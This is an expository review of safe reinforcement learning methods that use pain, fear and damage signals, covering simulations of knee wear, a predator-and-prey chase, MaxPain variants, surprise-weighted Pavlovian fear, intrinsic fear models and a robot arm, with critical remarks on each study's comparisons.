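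An agent can learn what is dangerous from others. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes agents that copy an expert's policy directly and others that use demonstrations to set their starting values before they learn by themselves. Watching another agent make a mistake is safer still, because the observer learns about the harm without suffering it.

A designer can also set pessimistic starting values. If the value of reaching towards a lit lamp starts at −5 instead of 0, the gripper withdraws the first time it sees the lamp and never gets burnt. Mahajan and Seymour interpret animals' fear of new things as a pessimistic starting value of this kind. But an inherited fear, like a learned one, can persist long after the danger has gone.

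Caution can depend on uncertainty instead. Gehring and Precup's method, which Mahajan and Seymour describe, keeps a score $C$ for how predictable each action is in each state:

$$C \leftarrow C - \eta_c\,(|\delta| + C)$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error and $\eta_c$ is a learning rate, so $C$ settles at minus the average size of the error. When choosing an action, the agent adds $\kappa C$ to the action's value. For a robot that has learned the true means, the average size of the error is 5.7 on the short route and 0 on the long one, so any $\kappa$ above about 0.18 makes it take the long route. But a robot that has not yet fallen has had no large errors on the short route, so this method gives little protection against a rare disaster. Related methods use uncertainty to set the strength of an inborn fear response, or penalise states that tend to come shortly before a catastrophe (intrinsic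 fear).

Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical results that stricter safety constraints slow reward learning, and that agents that are more sensitive to risk need more experience to learn.

### Watkins's six kinds of innate knowledge

Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, used his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, to examine how animals might learn efficient behaviour. According to Mahajan and Seymour, he listed six kinds of innate knowledge that guide learning. The gripper could have all of them.

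| Kind of innate knowledge | Example for the gripper |
|---|---|
| Physical capacities | Heat-resistant pads |
| Subjective reward systems | A punishment of −10 for a burn |
| Methods of representation and approximation | A separate input for the lamp |
| Initial policies, value functions and models | A low starting value for reaching towards a lit lamp |
| Bounds and constraints on policies, value functions and models | A ban on reaching above a set temperature |
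| Tendencies to experiment | A habit of approaching new objects slowly and measuring their heat from a distance |

A reflex would be one part of an initial policy. Most of the other entries shape what the agent learns, so "inborn" covers much more than fixed responses. The criteria of the previous pages also depend on innate knowledge. An agent can't safely learn by trial and error how pessimistic to be, so evolution or a designer has to supply $\beta$, $\zeta$ or $b$.

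### One life in one body

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, a preprint from September, asks what an agent can add to this inheritance when it has a single body and cannot test how much wear that body will stand. The main simulation concerns floor layers, whose best-paid work requires kneeling and wears out their knees. The condition of a knee, $M$, falls with the work:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t - \frac{d(a_t, M_t)}{\kappa}$$

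Here $d$ is the wear from the chosen work and $\kappa$ is the body's wear resistance, which differs between workers and which no worker can observe. Maass proves that two values of $\kappa$ become distinguishable only in proportion to the wear already suffered, so a worker can learn how tough a knee is only by wearing it down.

The agent's policy weights are set before its life begins and never change. The agent receives a noisy damage signal only while doing the work that causes the damage, and it remembers the signal it received during each kind of work. It can therefore learn despite its fixed weights, as Lange and Sprekeler's networks did.

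Once a year the agent divides its time among eight kinds of work by solving

$$\max_a \sum_j a_j\,\hat{y}_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j\,\hat{c}_j \le \tau$$

The share of time for work $j$ is $a_j$, its expected output is $\hat{y}_j$, its expected felt cost is $\hat{c}_j$, and $\tau$ is a ceiling on the total felt cost. The agent assumes zero felt cost for work it has never done or has forgotten.

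Under that assumption, an agent without a lasting memory returns to harmful work. In a simplified version, the worker does one job a year and the ceiling is 60. Kneeling to lay floors has an output of 100 and a knee load of 90, carpet laying 90 and 75, and screed work (spreading the layer under the floor) 75 and 55. The outputs and loads are from Maass, and the ceiling is invented.

| Year | Remembers only the last year | Remembers every year |
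|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kneeling | Kneeling |
| 2 | Carpet | Carpet |
| 3 | Kneeling | Screed |
| 4 | Carpet | Screed |

Both workers leave kneeling after one painful year and move to the best-paid job they haven't tried, which also hurts. By then the forgetful worker no longer remembers that kneeling hurt, so goes back to it because it pays best. The other worker remembers that both jobs hurt and moves to the gentle one. In the full simulation, workers with a one-year memory went back to the heavy work 6.6 times on average, and those with a lasting memory never did. A worker who forgets the pain before the next choice kneels every year and gains nothing from feeling it.

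### What the memory is worth

Maass ran the same 2,000 simulated bodies under each arrangement, from age 16 to at most 65. The last two rows come from separate agents that trained over about 20,000 simulated lives.

| Agent | Age at which work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing, works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels, remembers only the last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
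| Feels nothing, spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Trained on many lives, feels nothing | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained on many lives, feels and remembers | 59.9 | 32.9 |

Feeling and remembering together add 4.4 years of work. Without lasting memory, the gain is about one year, or as little as half a year, depending on how the program breaks ties between equally good plans. With memory, 69.3% of the bodies gain years and none lose any. The rest reach 65 with or without the signal, so it could have shortened their careers but not extended them. The results for output are more mixed, with gains for 76.9% of bodies and losses for 23.1%.

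Sudden injuries widen the gap between a temporary response and a lasting one. In another version of the simulation, where knees can tear, Maass compared a worker who avoids kneeling for two years after a tear, which he calls a reflex, with one who avoids it permanently. Among injured workers in the setting that best matched pension records, the two-year response added 5.8 years of work and the permanent one added 20.7. When wear reduced the knee's movement less, the gains were much closer, at 9.1 and 10.3 years respectively.

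One result in the table also favours fixed responses. A worker who never feels anything but spares the knee from the start works two years longer than the one who feels and remembers, though with less output. Maass also tested agents that carried a fixed list of how hard each job is on the knee. With one setting of the list, the working life was 61.6 years. With another, it was as long as that of the worker who feels and remembers, and output was higher, at 37.0 against 36.1. Maass replies that someone entering the trade does not know which work is gentlest. This is a fair answer about what a naive individual gains, but an engineer who can measure the loads in advance would do better to install the list.

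Training over many lives gives an agent something like that list, which explains why the signal adds so little to a trained agent. The signal extended its life by 0.65 years and reduced its output by 0.54. Maass had defined success in advance as at least two extra years without a fall in output, and reports that the trained agents met neither condition.

### When the damage signal pays

Maass derives three conditions for the signal to be useful. An individual agent must be unable to predict the threat beforehand, avoiding the threat must be cheap, and ignoring it must be expensive. In the model behind the proof, an agent does heavy work until something goes wrong. The first incident raises the chance of another from $p$ to $p^+$ per step, unless the agent switches to lighter work, which pays $c$ less. If an incident costs $L$, switching pays when

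$$c < (p^+ - p)\,L$$

Suppose the first incident raises the monthly risk from 1% to 14% and each incident causes a loss of 50. Lighter work is then worth choosing if the loss from it is less than 6.5 a month. All three conditions are necessary, but Maass does not claim that together they guarantee a benefit.

To test the three conditions, Maass predicted that the signal and memory would help in any world that met all of them, and then built one. Each machine in a fleet can do eight kinds of work with nearly equal pay, one of which it cannot tolerate, and a third incident ends its service. After training with no bonus for random exploration, 15% of machines with both the signal and the memory were lost, compared with 55% of those without the signal and 53% of those without the memory. With the usual bonus, the median loss for machines with both was 38%, which missed the target Maass had set.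 When only 9% of machines had a defect, which is closer to the field data Maass cites, the benefit shrank, and with the bonus it disappeared.

Under a second training method, machines without the memory module did as well as those with it, apparently because they could infer their past from their previous actions. An agent has to carry that information forward somehow, but it may not need a dedicated memory to do so.

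For a simulated care robot that lifts patients, the signal helped a great deal, but adding the memory reduced the benefit. The robot kept its certification for 51.5 months without the signal, 323.3 months with it, and 289.2 months with both the signal and the memory. Because the robot has information on how much each activity loads each motor, it can use one set of motor readings to work out the harm from every activity, including those it has never tried. It therefore has no false impression of painless work for the memory to correct, and the memory only makes it more cautious than it needs to be.

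A simulated rover gained 195.8 months from the signal, but a rover that was cautious from the start gained 181.2 of those months. The rover's wear follows predictably from its load, so it doesn't meet the first condition, and a fixed rule does nearly as well as sensing.

### What rests on modelling choices

The floor layers are a weaker test of the three conditions than the fleet. Maass accepts that a single knee does not meet the third condition, and attributes the gain there to the separate argument about forgetting and returning. That argument depends on the assumption that unfamiliar work is painless. When Maass gave workers a realistic idea of what each job would feel like, the total gain hardly changed, but memory's share of it fell from 76% to 60%. With somewhat exaggerated expectations, memory's share fell to zero.

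Noise in the signal also hides wear resistance. Everything the agent observes between the ages of 20 and 40 explains at most 4% of the differences in wear resistance between bodies. Without the noise and the differences in sensitivity between workers, the signal alone would explain 63–75%, and a worker could estimate the knee's wear resistance fairly well.

Maass had no data on the spread of wear resistance, so he chose that too, and found gains of 3.1 to 5.6 years across the range he tried. He also estimated the output of each kind of work himself. His figure for how much movement a worn knee loses has more support, because he compared three settings with pension records for Swedish construction workers. Only the middle setting came within a factor of four of both the disability rate and the share of early exits. In the mildest setting, feeling and remembering added 1.5 years but reduced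 output.

The most important choice in the simulation is whether anything else limits kneeling. Real floor layers spend about 41% of the day in work that loads the knee, while the simulated worker who feels nothing spends 62%. When Maass added a work rule capping everyone's kneeling, the agent that felt and remembered worked 1.0 year less than the one that felt nothing, and 43.6% of bodies lost years. He considers this comparison unfair. Pain may be why real workers kneel as little as they do, in which case the cap gives the worker who feels nothing the benefit of other people's pain. But he accepts that an agent does not need the signal and the memory where such a rule exists.

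## Simulated agents that combine inborn responses with learning

An agent with both inborn and learned responses needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. Simulations are useful for studying this because researchers can remove one response, run the same agent again and measure the harm. Researchers less often check whether a single learner with better settings would do as well, which limits what they can conclude from their results.

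### A prey with three controllers

*Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots* (Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues, about 2017) describes a simulated prey that flees a predator across a map with obstacles. The predator always heads for the prey in a nearly straight line, and the prey moves twice for each of the predator's moves. At every step the prey receives a punishment based on the distance between them, from −5 when the predator is within a tenth of the map's width to 0 when it is more than half the map away. An episode ends when the prey gets that far away or hides behind an obstacle.

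The inborn controller is a small neural network. Piccolo and colleagues divided the map into 49 areas. The network receives the contents of the prey's own area and the eight around it (empty, obstacle or predator) and outputs a direction. A genetic algorithm evolved its connection weights over 15,000 generations of 500 networks, scoring each network on 28 chases of 80 steps. The weights never changed after that. Nothing the prey experiences can alter what triggers the controller, so it is closer to a fixed reflex that responds to the predator at a distance, although the researchers call it Pavlovian.

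The model-free controller learns a value for each state and uses the same prediction errors to adjust its preference for the action it has just taken. Each of the 1,176 states combines the prey's area, the predator's direction and a rough distance. The model-based controller stores the last four outcomes of each action in each state. Before every move, it simulates each of nine actions ten times, five steps ahead, and usually picks the one with the best average. It assigns no punishment to actions it has never tried, which makes it explore but is the opposite of the pessimistic starting values that protect a novice.

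A rule based on surprise decides which controller acts. It keeps a running average of bad surprises,

$$\bar\delta_{neg} \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar\delta_{neg} + 0.1\,\min(\delta, 0)$$

and a similar average, $\bar\delta_{pos}$, of good ones.

| Condition | Controller in charge |
|---|---|
| $\bar\delta_{neg}$ below −7 and the last punishment worse than −3 | Inborn |
| Otherwise, $\bar\delta_{neg}$ below −3 or $\bar\delta_{pos}$ above 1 | Model-based |
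| Otherwise | Model-free |

(In the published formula the inequality with −3 points the other way, which would put the model-based controller in charge when little was going wrong. The explanation around the formula contradicts that, so it is probably a misprint.)

The averaging makes the inborn controller take over more slowly than one would expect of a reflex. If every step produced a prediction error of −10, the average would pass −7 only on the twelfth step.

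Each controller learned or evolved to escape when working alone. Adding the inborn network to the model-free learner improved performance in early episodes but slightly worsened it in later ones. Adding the model-based controller to the model-free one had the same effect. The table gives the gain from adding model-based control to prey that already had the other two controllers, averaged over ten runs. The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming each episode counts equally.

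| Episodes from the start | Average gain in reward | Average gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1375 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.1723 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.1891 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.1772 | 0.16 |
| 750 | 0.1565 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1283 | 0.04 |

By the thousandth episode the gain had almost disappeared, and over a longer run the prey with three controllers did worse than the prey with two.

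The later loss occurs because, once the model-free controller has learned the map, the other controllers mostly replace its actions with worse ones. The inborn network receives no input about the prey's position on the map, and the model-based controller plans from at most four memories of each action. Piccolo and colleagues suggest that the loss may be specific to stable environments and that better settings could reduce it. But they did not run the chase in a continually changing environment, where one would expect the extra controllers to be useful.

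The simulation also can't show that the inborn response is necessary. When a predator catches up, the prey loses at most 5 per step and never dies, so a prey without the inborn response survives its early mistakes and ends up doing slightly better than one with it.

The early gain also required scoring all those networks beforehand, which took about 16.8 billion simulated steps (15,000 × 500 × 28 × 80), while the model-free learner started from nothing. A fairer comparison would be with a single model-free learner whose starting preferences came from the same evolution, since it would begin with the inherited knowledge and could later overwrite it. A learning rate above the 0.02 that Piccolo and colleagues used might also have closed some of the gap. They tried neither, so their results support inherited knowledge more than they support keeping it in a separate controller.

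### Fleeing a predator that has become harmless

After the prey had learned to escape, Piccolo and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward, so that being close to the predator was rewarded and the best policy was to stay put or approach. One prey kept the usual settings. For the other, they raised the threshold that $\bar\delta_{pos}$ has to pass before the model-based controller takes over. They measured how long each prey took to hide or to get a quarter of the map away. The ordinary prey soon took much longer to do either, while the prey with the higher threshold adjusted far more slowly.

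The altered prey is a model of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers adopt the theory that people with the disorder rely too much on habits when they avoid harm. In one experiment, patients kept responding after the experimenters had made the punishment harmless. The simulation shows that relying too much on habits can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers built the failure in when they raised the threshold, and a slower model-free learner would presumably also have kept fleeing. The prey also faced a reversal rather than a devaluation test, because it had to discover the change by meeting the predator, whereas the experimenters told the patients about it.

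Still, the reversal is the best argument in this work for having more than one learner. With a learning rate of 0.02, a stored value needs about 34 updates to move halfway to a new target, but four new outcomes replace everything the model-based controller has stored about an action. A single learner with a high learning rate would also adjust quickly, but its values would fluctuate with every chance event.

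### Separate values for reward and punishment

All of the prey's controllers learn from, or evolved under, one number. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, asked whether an agent does better to learn about rewards and punishments separately. Their algorithm, MaxPain, splits each outcome into a positive part $r^+$ and a negative part $r^-$ and learns a value for each. In simplified form, the two targets are

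$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a')$$

$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a')$$

The first is ordinary Q-learning on rewards alone. The second is calculated as if the agent will take the most painful action available at every later step, so it measures how bad things could get. The agent chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two.

Suppose a robot at a fork can take a narrow path or a wide one to its charger. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. On the narrow path, the robot reaches the charger on its third step but could walk off a ledge on its second. On the wide path, it reaches the charger on its fifth step and cannot fall.

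| Path | Ordinary Q-learning | $Q^+$ | $Q^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.9 |
| Wide | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |

With ordinary Q-learning, the robot learns to take the narrow path, even if the punishment for falling is increased. This is because the method assumes that the robot will step correctly at the ledge, although it is still trying actions at random. With MaxPain, which gives reward a weight of $w$ and punishment a weight of $1-w$, the robot takes the wide path unless $w$ is above about 0.85.

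Elfwing and Seymour tested the method in a grid world, where the agent moves one square at a time, and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report that the method substantially improved early exploration and learning and made behaviour much safer.

A single learner could get the same result in this example. Pessimistic Q-learning, with its weight $\beta$ on the worst next action, gives the narrow path a value of $0.81 - 1.71\beta$, so the robot takes the wide path at any $\beta$ above about 0.09. Unlike this learner, a MaxPain agent can change the weight on punishment later without relearning its values, and a large reward cannot cancel out its stored record of harm.

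### MaxPain with neural networks

The work since 2017 has mostly moved MaxPain into neural networks. Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe published a deep-learning version, Deep MaxPain, in 2018. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes softDMP, which replaces the hard maximum and minimum with softer averages. It also sorts experiences into two stores, one for training each value. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, go further by letting the two sides influence each other while they learn. In their method, klDMP, the reward-seeking policy is

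$$\pi^+(a \mid s) \propto \neg\pi^-(a \mid s)\,\exp[\eta\, Q^+(s,a)]$$

Here $\neg\pi^-$ is the pain-avoiding policy. If that policy rarely takes an action, the action needs a higher reward value for the reward-seeking policy to choose it, and a smaller $\eta$ strengthens this effect. The pain-avoiding policy depends on the reward-seeking one in the same way.

Wang and Uchibe tested klDMP in three mazes on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for a collision. Wang and Uchibe compared klDMP with other methods, including a deep Q-network (DQN), which is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of values. Another was soft Q-learning, which also learns one value but averages over the next actions instead of assuming the robot will take the best one.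 They ran each method five times.

DQN took the longest paths and collided most often. Soft Q-learning collided much less, though its paths were still long. softDMP cut collisions quickly at the start, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first but was steadier by the end.

Soft Q-learning led to fewer collisions than DQN without using a separate punishment value, so a single learner can achieve some of the safety. The rest of the comparison is also uneven, because Wang and Uchibe searched for the best klDMP settings in the new study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. Only the methods with two values had separate stores of experience, and those stores alone made a large difference in the grid-world tests. When the researchers coupled the two policies strongly and put all experience in one store, the agents often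 ended up taking shortcuts regardless of collisions.

It is also unclear how much the coupling contributes. The best value of $\eta$ was 1,000. At that setting, if the pain-avoiding policy favours one action over another by nine to one, a difference of only 0.0022 in their reward values cancels the preference. The coupling should matter early in learning, when all reward values are close to zero, but have little effect on the policy once those values differ.

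A better-tuned single learner is a strong alternative to klDMP. *ROSARL* (2023) describes an agent that learns from reward alone but estimates how large the penalty for an unsafe state should be. In a difficult simulated navigation task, it failed far less often than several established methods, including two that treat safety as a separate constraint. It also earned less reward, partly because the task rewards the agent for moving towards the goal. Wang and Uchibe did not compare klDMP with a learner of this kind.

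### Fear that depends on surprise

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a Pavlovian avoidance model in which learned fear strengthens only an inborn set of withdrawal actions, whereas MaxPain's punishment value can apply to any action. The model's response is Pavlovian in the full sense, unlike the prey's evolved response.

The model has an ordinary Q-learner that receives both rewards and punishments. Beside it, a fear system receives only the punishment $p = -\min(R, 0)$, where $R$ is the reward, and learns how much punishment to expect from each state:

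$$V_p(s) \leftarrow V_p(s) + \alpha\,[\,p + \gamma V_p(s') - V_p(s)\,]$$

A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 combines the two into a score for each action:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega V_p(s) \quad \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal}$$

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The agent chooses an action by applying a softmax to these scores. Suppose the gripper can either reach for a part beside the hot plate or withdraw. Reaching has a value of 0.5, withdrawing has a value of 0, and the expected punishment is 0.4. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, the weight has a large effect on the choice.

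| $\omega$ | Score for reaching | Score for withdrawing | Chance of reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 4% |

The value of 0.5 already includes the risk of a burn, so in this example the fear system counts the same harm twice. This makes the gripper safer but can stop it from doing worthwhile work.

To limit this problem, Mahajan and colleagues make the weight depend on recent prediction errors. The agent keeps a running average $\Omega$ of their size, ignoring their sign, and scales it:

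$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Omega\alpha)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega\alpha\,|\delta| \qquad\quad \omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\,1)$$

Fear has more influence when outcomes keep surprising the agent, and the Q-learner gains control as they become predictable. In the main simulation $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\alpha_\Omega$ is 0.6 and $\kappa$ is 6.5, so an average error of about 0.15 is enough to give fear complete control. Good surprises also increase fear's influence, so an agent that unexpectedly finds a reward becomes more inclined to withdraw for a while.

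### Fixed and flexible weights

In the main grid world, the agent starts in one corner and looks for a goal worth 1 in the opposite corner. Some squares give a punishment of 0.1, and one move in ten goes sideways. Over 1,000 episodes, averaged across ten runs, the pure Q-learner suffered more pain than agents with a moderate fixed weight. The agent with $\omega = 0.5$ suffered the least pain of the fixed-weight agents but needed more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it kept withdrawing and took so long to find the goal that the pain added up.

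The flexible agent incurred almost as little pain as the agent with a weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its weight rose during learning, then fell and settled at 0.42. The sideways moves kept producing errors, which kept the weight from falling to zero.

Mahajan and colleagues again searched for good settings unevenly. They tuned $\kappa$ and $\alpha_\Omega$ for each environment, but the only fixed weights in this comparison were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Since the flexible weight ends at 0.42, a fixed weight of 0.3 or 0.4 would have been a natural comparison. The researchers accept that tuning limits their claim, and say only that some settings ease the conflict between safety and efficiency.

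Another simulation shows a drawback of fear. One arm of a T-shaped maze holds a reward of 0.1, and the other holds a reward of 1 behind painful squares that carry a total penalty of at least 0.5. With discounting, the larger reward is only slightly better, and the pure Q-learner visits both arms about equally. As a fixed $\omega$ increases, the agent visits the painful arm less and fails to learn how valuable it is. A separate memory of punishment that no reward can erase puts a soft limit on losses, but it can also keep the agent from learning that a loss was worth taking. Mahajan reports in an appendix to his thesis that a flexible weight helped when the reward moved, which is some evidence that it suits changing environments.

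The model gives little protection to an agent whose first mistake could be fatal. In the grid worlds, both $\Omega$ and $V_p$ start at zero, so the newborn agent has no fear, and an error of 0.1 raises $\omega$ only to about 0.04. The agent becomes cautious after repeated surprises, and a pessimistic starting value would protect it sooner. Mahajan and colleagues mention such starting values as one way evolution might supply the inborn part. In their simulations, they instead obtained the withdrawal actions by training an agent in the same grid world on punishments alone, which gave the fear system accurate information about the map.

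They also say that an instrumental learner more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, and they do not claim the fear system is necessary. A criterion such as CVaR might also produce similar caution. Their case for a separate system rests more on biology, because researchers have a good idea of which brain areas handle Pavlovian fear but have had trouble finding one for punishment sensitivity.

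### The test with 28 people

Mahajan and colleagues looked for a flexible weight in people using a virtual-reality task with painful electric shocks. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or withdrew their hand. Touching was correct for one colour and withdrawing for another. The correct action led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. For the other two colours, either action had a 50% chance of a shock in the first 120 trials. After that, touching became correct for one and withdrawing for the other.

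This design can separate a Pavlovian bias from a simple dislike of shocks. A person who dislikes shocks more should learn to touch a jellyfish when touching it prevents a shock. A Pavlovian bias would make that person pull back anyway, and the model predicts that this happens most while the outcomes are uncertain.

Participants received 89 shocks on average. Someone choosing at random would receive 120 on average, and someone who always knew the correct action would receive 66, so participants clearly learned. But the direct measures of withdrawal bias, in choices and in reaction times, were not statistically significant. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noisy measures, which could not distinguish a Pavlovian withdrawal from a random try.

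The positive evidence comes from four models that the researchers fitted to the choices: a plain learner, one with a constant bias towards one action, one that also had a fixed Pavlovian weight, and one with a flexible weight. The flexible model scored best at predicting data it had not been fitted to, both for choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. Adding the constant bias, which for most people was towards touching the jellyfish, improved the score most, followed by changing the weight from fixed to flexible.

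This evidence supports the flexible weight but falls short of showing that people have one. Uncertainty and the fitted weight both only fell during the experiment, so anything else that wears off with time, such as initial nervousness about the shocks, could have produced the same decline in the weight. The researchers note that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable in the second half. It would also be useful to test a model in which the constant bias simply drifts with practice, which was not among the four they compared.

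Mahajan's thesis treats the misplaced withdrawals as a flaw in the scheme. It proposes a way for the dopamine system to combine several values optimally, so that a learned fear would no longer have to push the agent towards a fixed set of actions.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

The agents in these grid worlds store their values in tables, where an entry changes only when the agent revisits that state. A neural network stores all its values in shared weights, so training on one state can change its estimates for others. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016, last revised in 2018) shows that an agent that has learned to avoid a disaster can repeat it, because the agent stops visiting the dangerous states while training on other states changes its estimates for them.

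A DQN usually trains on small random batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. Early in training the buffer contains many crashes, and the network learns to avoid them. But if the buffer holds 100,000 steps, it contains no crashes once the agent has gone that many steps without one. Training then no longer keeps the values of dangerous actions low, and as the network goes on adjusting to safe states, those values can drift upward until the agent crashes again. A larger punishment doesn't solve this, because it disappears from the buffer along with the crash. Keeping every experience doesn't solve it either, because the batches then rarely include a crash. With 100 crashes in a million steps, a batch of 32 would include one about once in 300 updates.

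Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the effect. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more for standing higher up, but falls off after going too far right. The solution is to move right until a certain point and left when beyond it. A DQN quickly learned this, but with further training it switched to always moving right, which leads to a fall in about 50 moves from the middle of the hill. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate levelled off above zero.

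Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a catastrophe will follow state $s$ within a few steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states just before it into a danger buffer that it never empties. It puts states from further back into a safe buffer, and it trains the fear model on equal numbers from each. The Q-learner's target then becomes (leaving out discounting)

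$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. However long the agent stays safe, half of the fear model's training examples are still dangerous states.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, the result depended on how many moves before a failure the fear model covered. When it covered only the last five, some agents kept failing because by then it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues widened it to 20 moves, and the agents did far better than the plain DQN.

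Results were more varied on three Atari video games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with fear lost fewer lives and scored more than the plain DQN. In Seaquest, it scored more but lost lives at a similar rate. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the plain DQN scored nothing within the few thousand episodes allowed, while the agent with fear improved rapidly. Freeway gives points only for a successful crossing, so the plain DQN was not penalized when a car hit the chicken. A DQN with a penalty for each hit would have been a fairer comparison, and the difference in this game may have little to do with forgetting.

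If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With the Atari setting of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the maximum loss is 0.005. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40, so once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025 the limit covers the full range of rewards and guarantees nothing. The best policy in that game may exceed this fraction, because the best place to stand is close to the edge.

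Of the four lines of work, this one provides the best argument against using a single learner. Lipton and colleagues tried the obvious simple fix, a DQN that replayed its catastrophes more often than other experiences, but it did no better than a plain DQN. They suspect that the agent needs information about the wider zone of danger before a catastrophe as well as the memory of the catastrophe itself. However, the argument applies only to learners that forget, which the gripper's table of values would not do. Lipton and colleagues also tested only one type of network, from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, and tried few alternatives.

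The fear model is also not a reflex, because it contains no inborn movement and starts with no information about any danger. The designer supplies only the ability to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, and the agent has to suffer several before the model becomes useful. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) returns to the idea, treating fear as a signal that an agent generates for itself by recalling earlier encounters. It draws on the biology of the amygdala, the hippocampus and the frontal lobe.

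The frontal lobe can inhibit fear, but the 2016 design has no equivalent. Because its danger buffer never empties, the agent has no good way to learn that a danger has gone. It avoids the feared states, so it collects no safe examples from them, and the old danger examples remain in every batch. Animals can also struggle to give up avoidance that no longer serves a purpose. Lipton and colleagues did not test this problem in their agent, because the dangers stayed the same in all five of their environments.

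## Simulated agents that sense damage and maintain a body

The agents in the previous section learned about harm from punishments for collisions, falls and close encounters with a predator. A designer can instead give the controller a damage reading as an extra input, as one could with the gripper's heat reading. The designer can also choose a set point, the target level for an internal quantity such as the temperature of the gripper's pads, and reward every change that brings the quantity closer to it.

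### Damage as a penalty or an input

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared using a damage signal as a penalty with using it as an input on the same task. They simulated one arm of the NAO, a small humanoid robot, with only a shoulder and an elbow joint. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. Nothing could break, but the damage signal came on when a joint entered the outer tenth of its range at either end, and was strongest at the mechanical limit.

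Every arm received a reward of 10 for reaching the target. In the first of four conditions, the arms received only this reward. In the second, they also lost up to 0.1 per step depending on the damage signal. In the third, they received the signal as two extra inputs, and in the fourth, they had both the penalty and the inputs. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to select the learning rates, network sizes and other settings separately for each condition, to minimize the final reaching error. They then trained the best networks from ten random starting points, with 20 passes through 1,000 reaches. They based the statistics on the four best sets of settings in each condition.

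| Compared with reward alone | Penalty | Input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | 44% worse (p < 0.001) | 1% better (p = 1.00) | 19% worse (p = 0.03) |
| Damage signal during learning | 50% more (p < 0.001) | 3% less (p = 0.90) | 27% more (p < 0.001) |
| Final reaching error | 7% lower (p = 0.96) | 31% lower (p = 0.15) | 9% lower (p = 0.93) |
| Damage signal after learning | 23% more (p = 0.44) | 22% less (p = 0.49) | 18% more (p = 0.64) |

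The penalty clearly slowed learning and increased harm during training, presumably because an arm that learns slowly makes more clumsy movements. The benefit of the input is much less certain. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that it makes reaching more precise, and they present this as the difference their analysis found. But with p = 0.15 and a confidence interval that includes zero, chance could explain the 31% difference. The paper better supports the narrower claim that an input is better than a penalty. After learning, arms with the input produced 36% less damage signal than arms with the penalty (p = 0.02).

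The damage signal also added no new information, because it depended only on the joint angles, which the network already received. Any benefit must therefore come from making a useful distinction easier to learn. A damage signal might help more if the body could be damaged in ways that its posture does not reveal.

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the penalty did harm because adding it to the reward loses information. For example, a reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 looks the same as a reward of 10. That could not have happened with their final settings, where a successful step gave between 9.9 and 10 and any other step between −0.1 and 0. Their learning rule seems a more likely cause. The part of the network that chooses movements learns only from outcomes that are better than expected, so a penalty does not directly make a movement rarer and only gives the part that predicts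 future reward more to learn.

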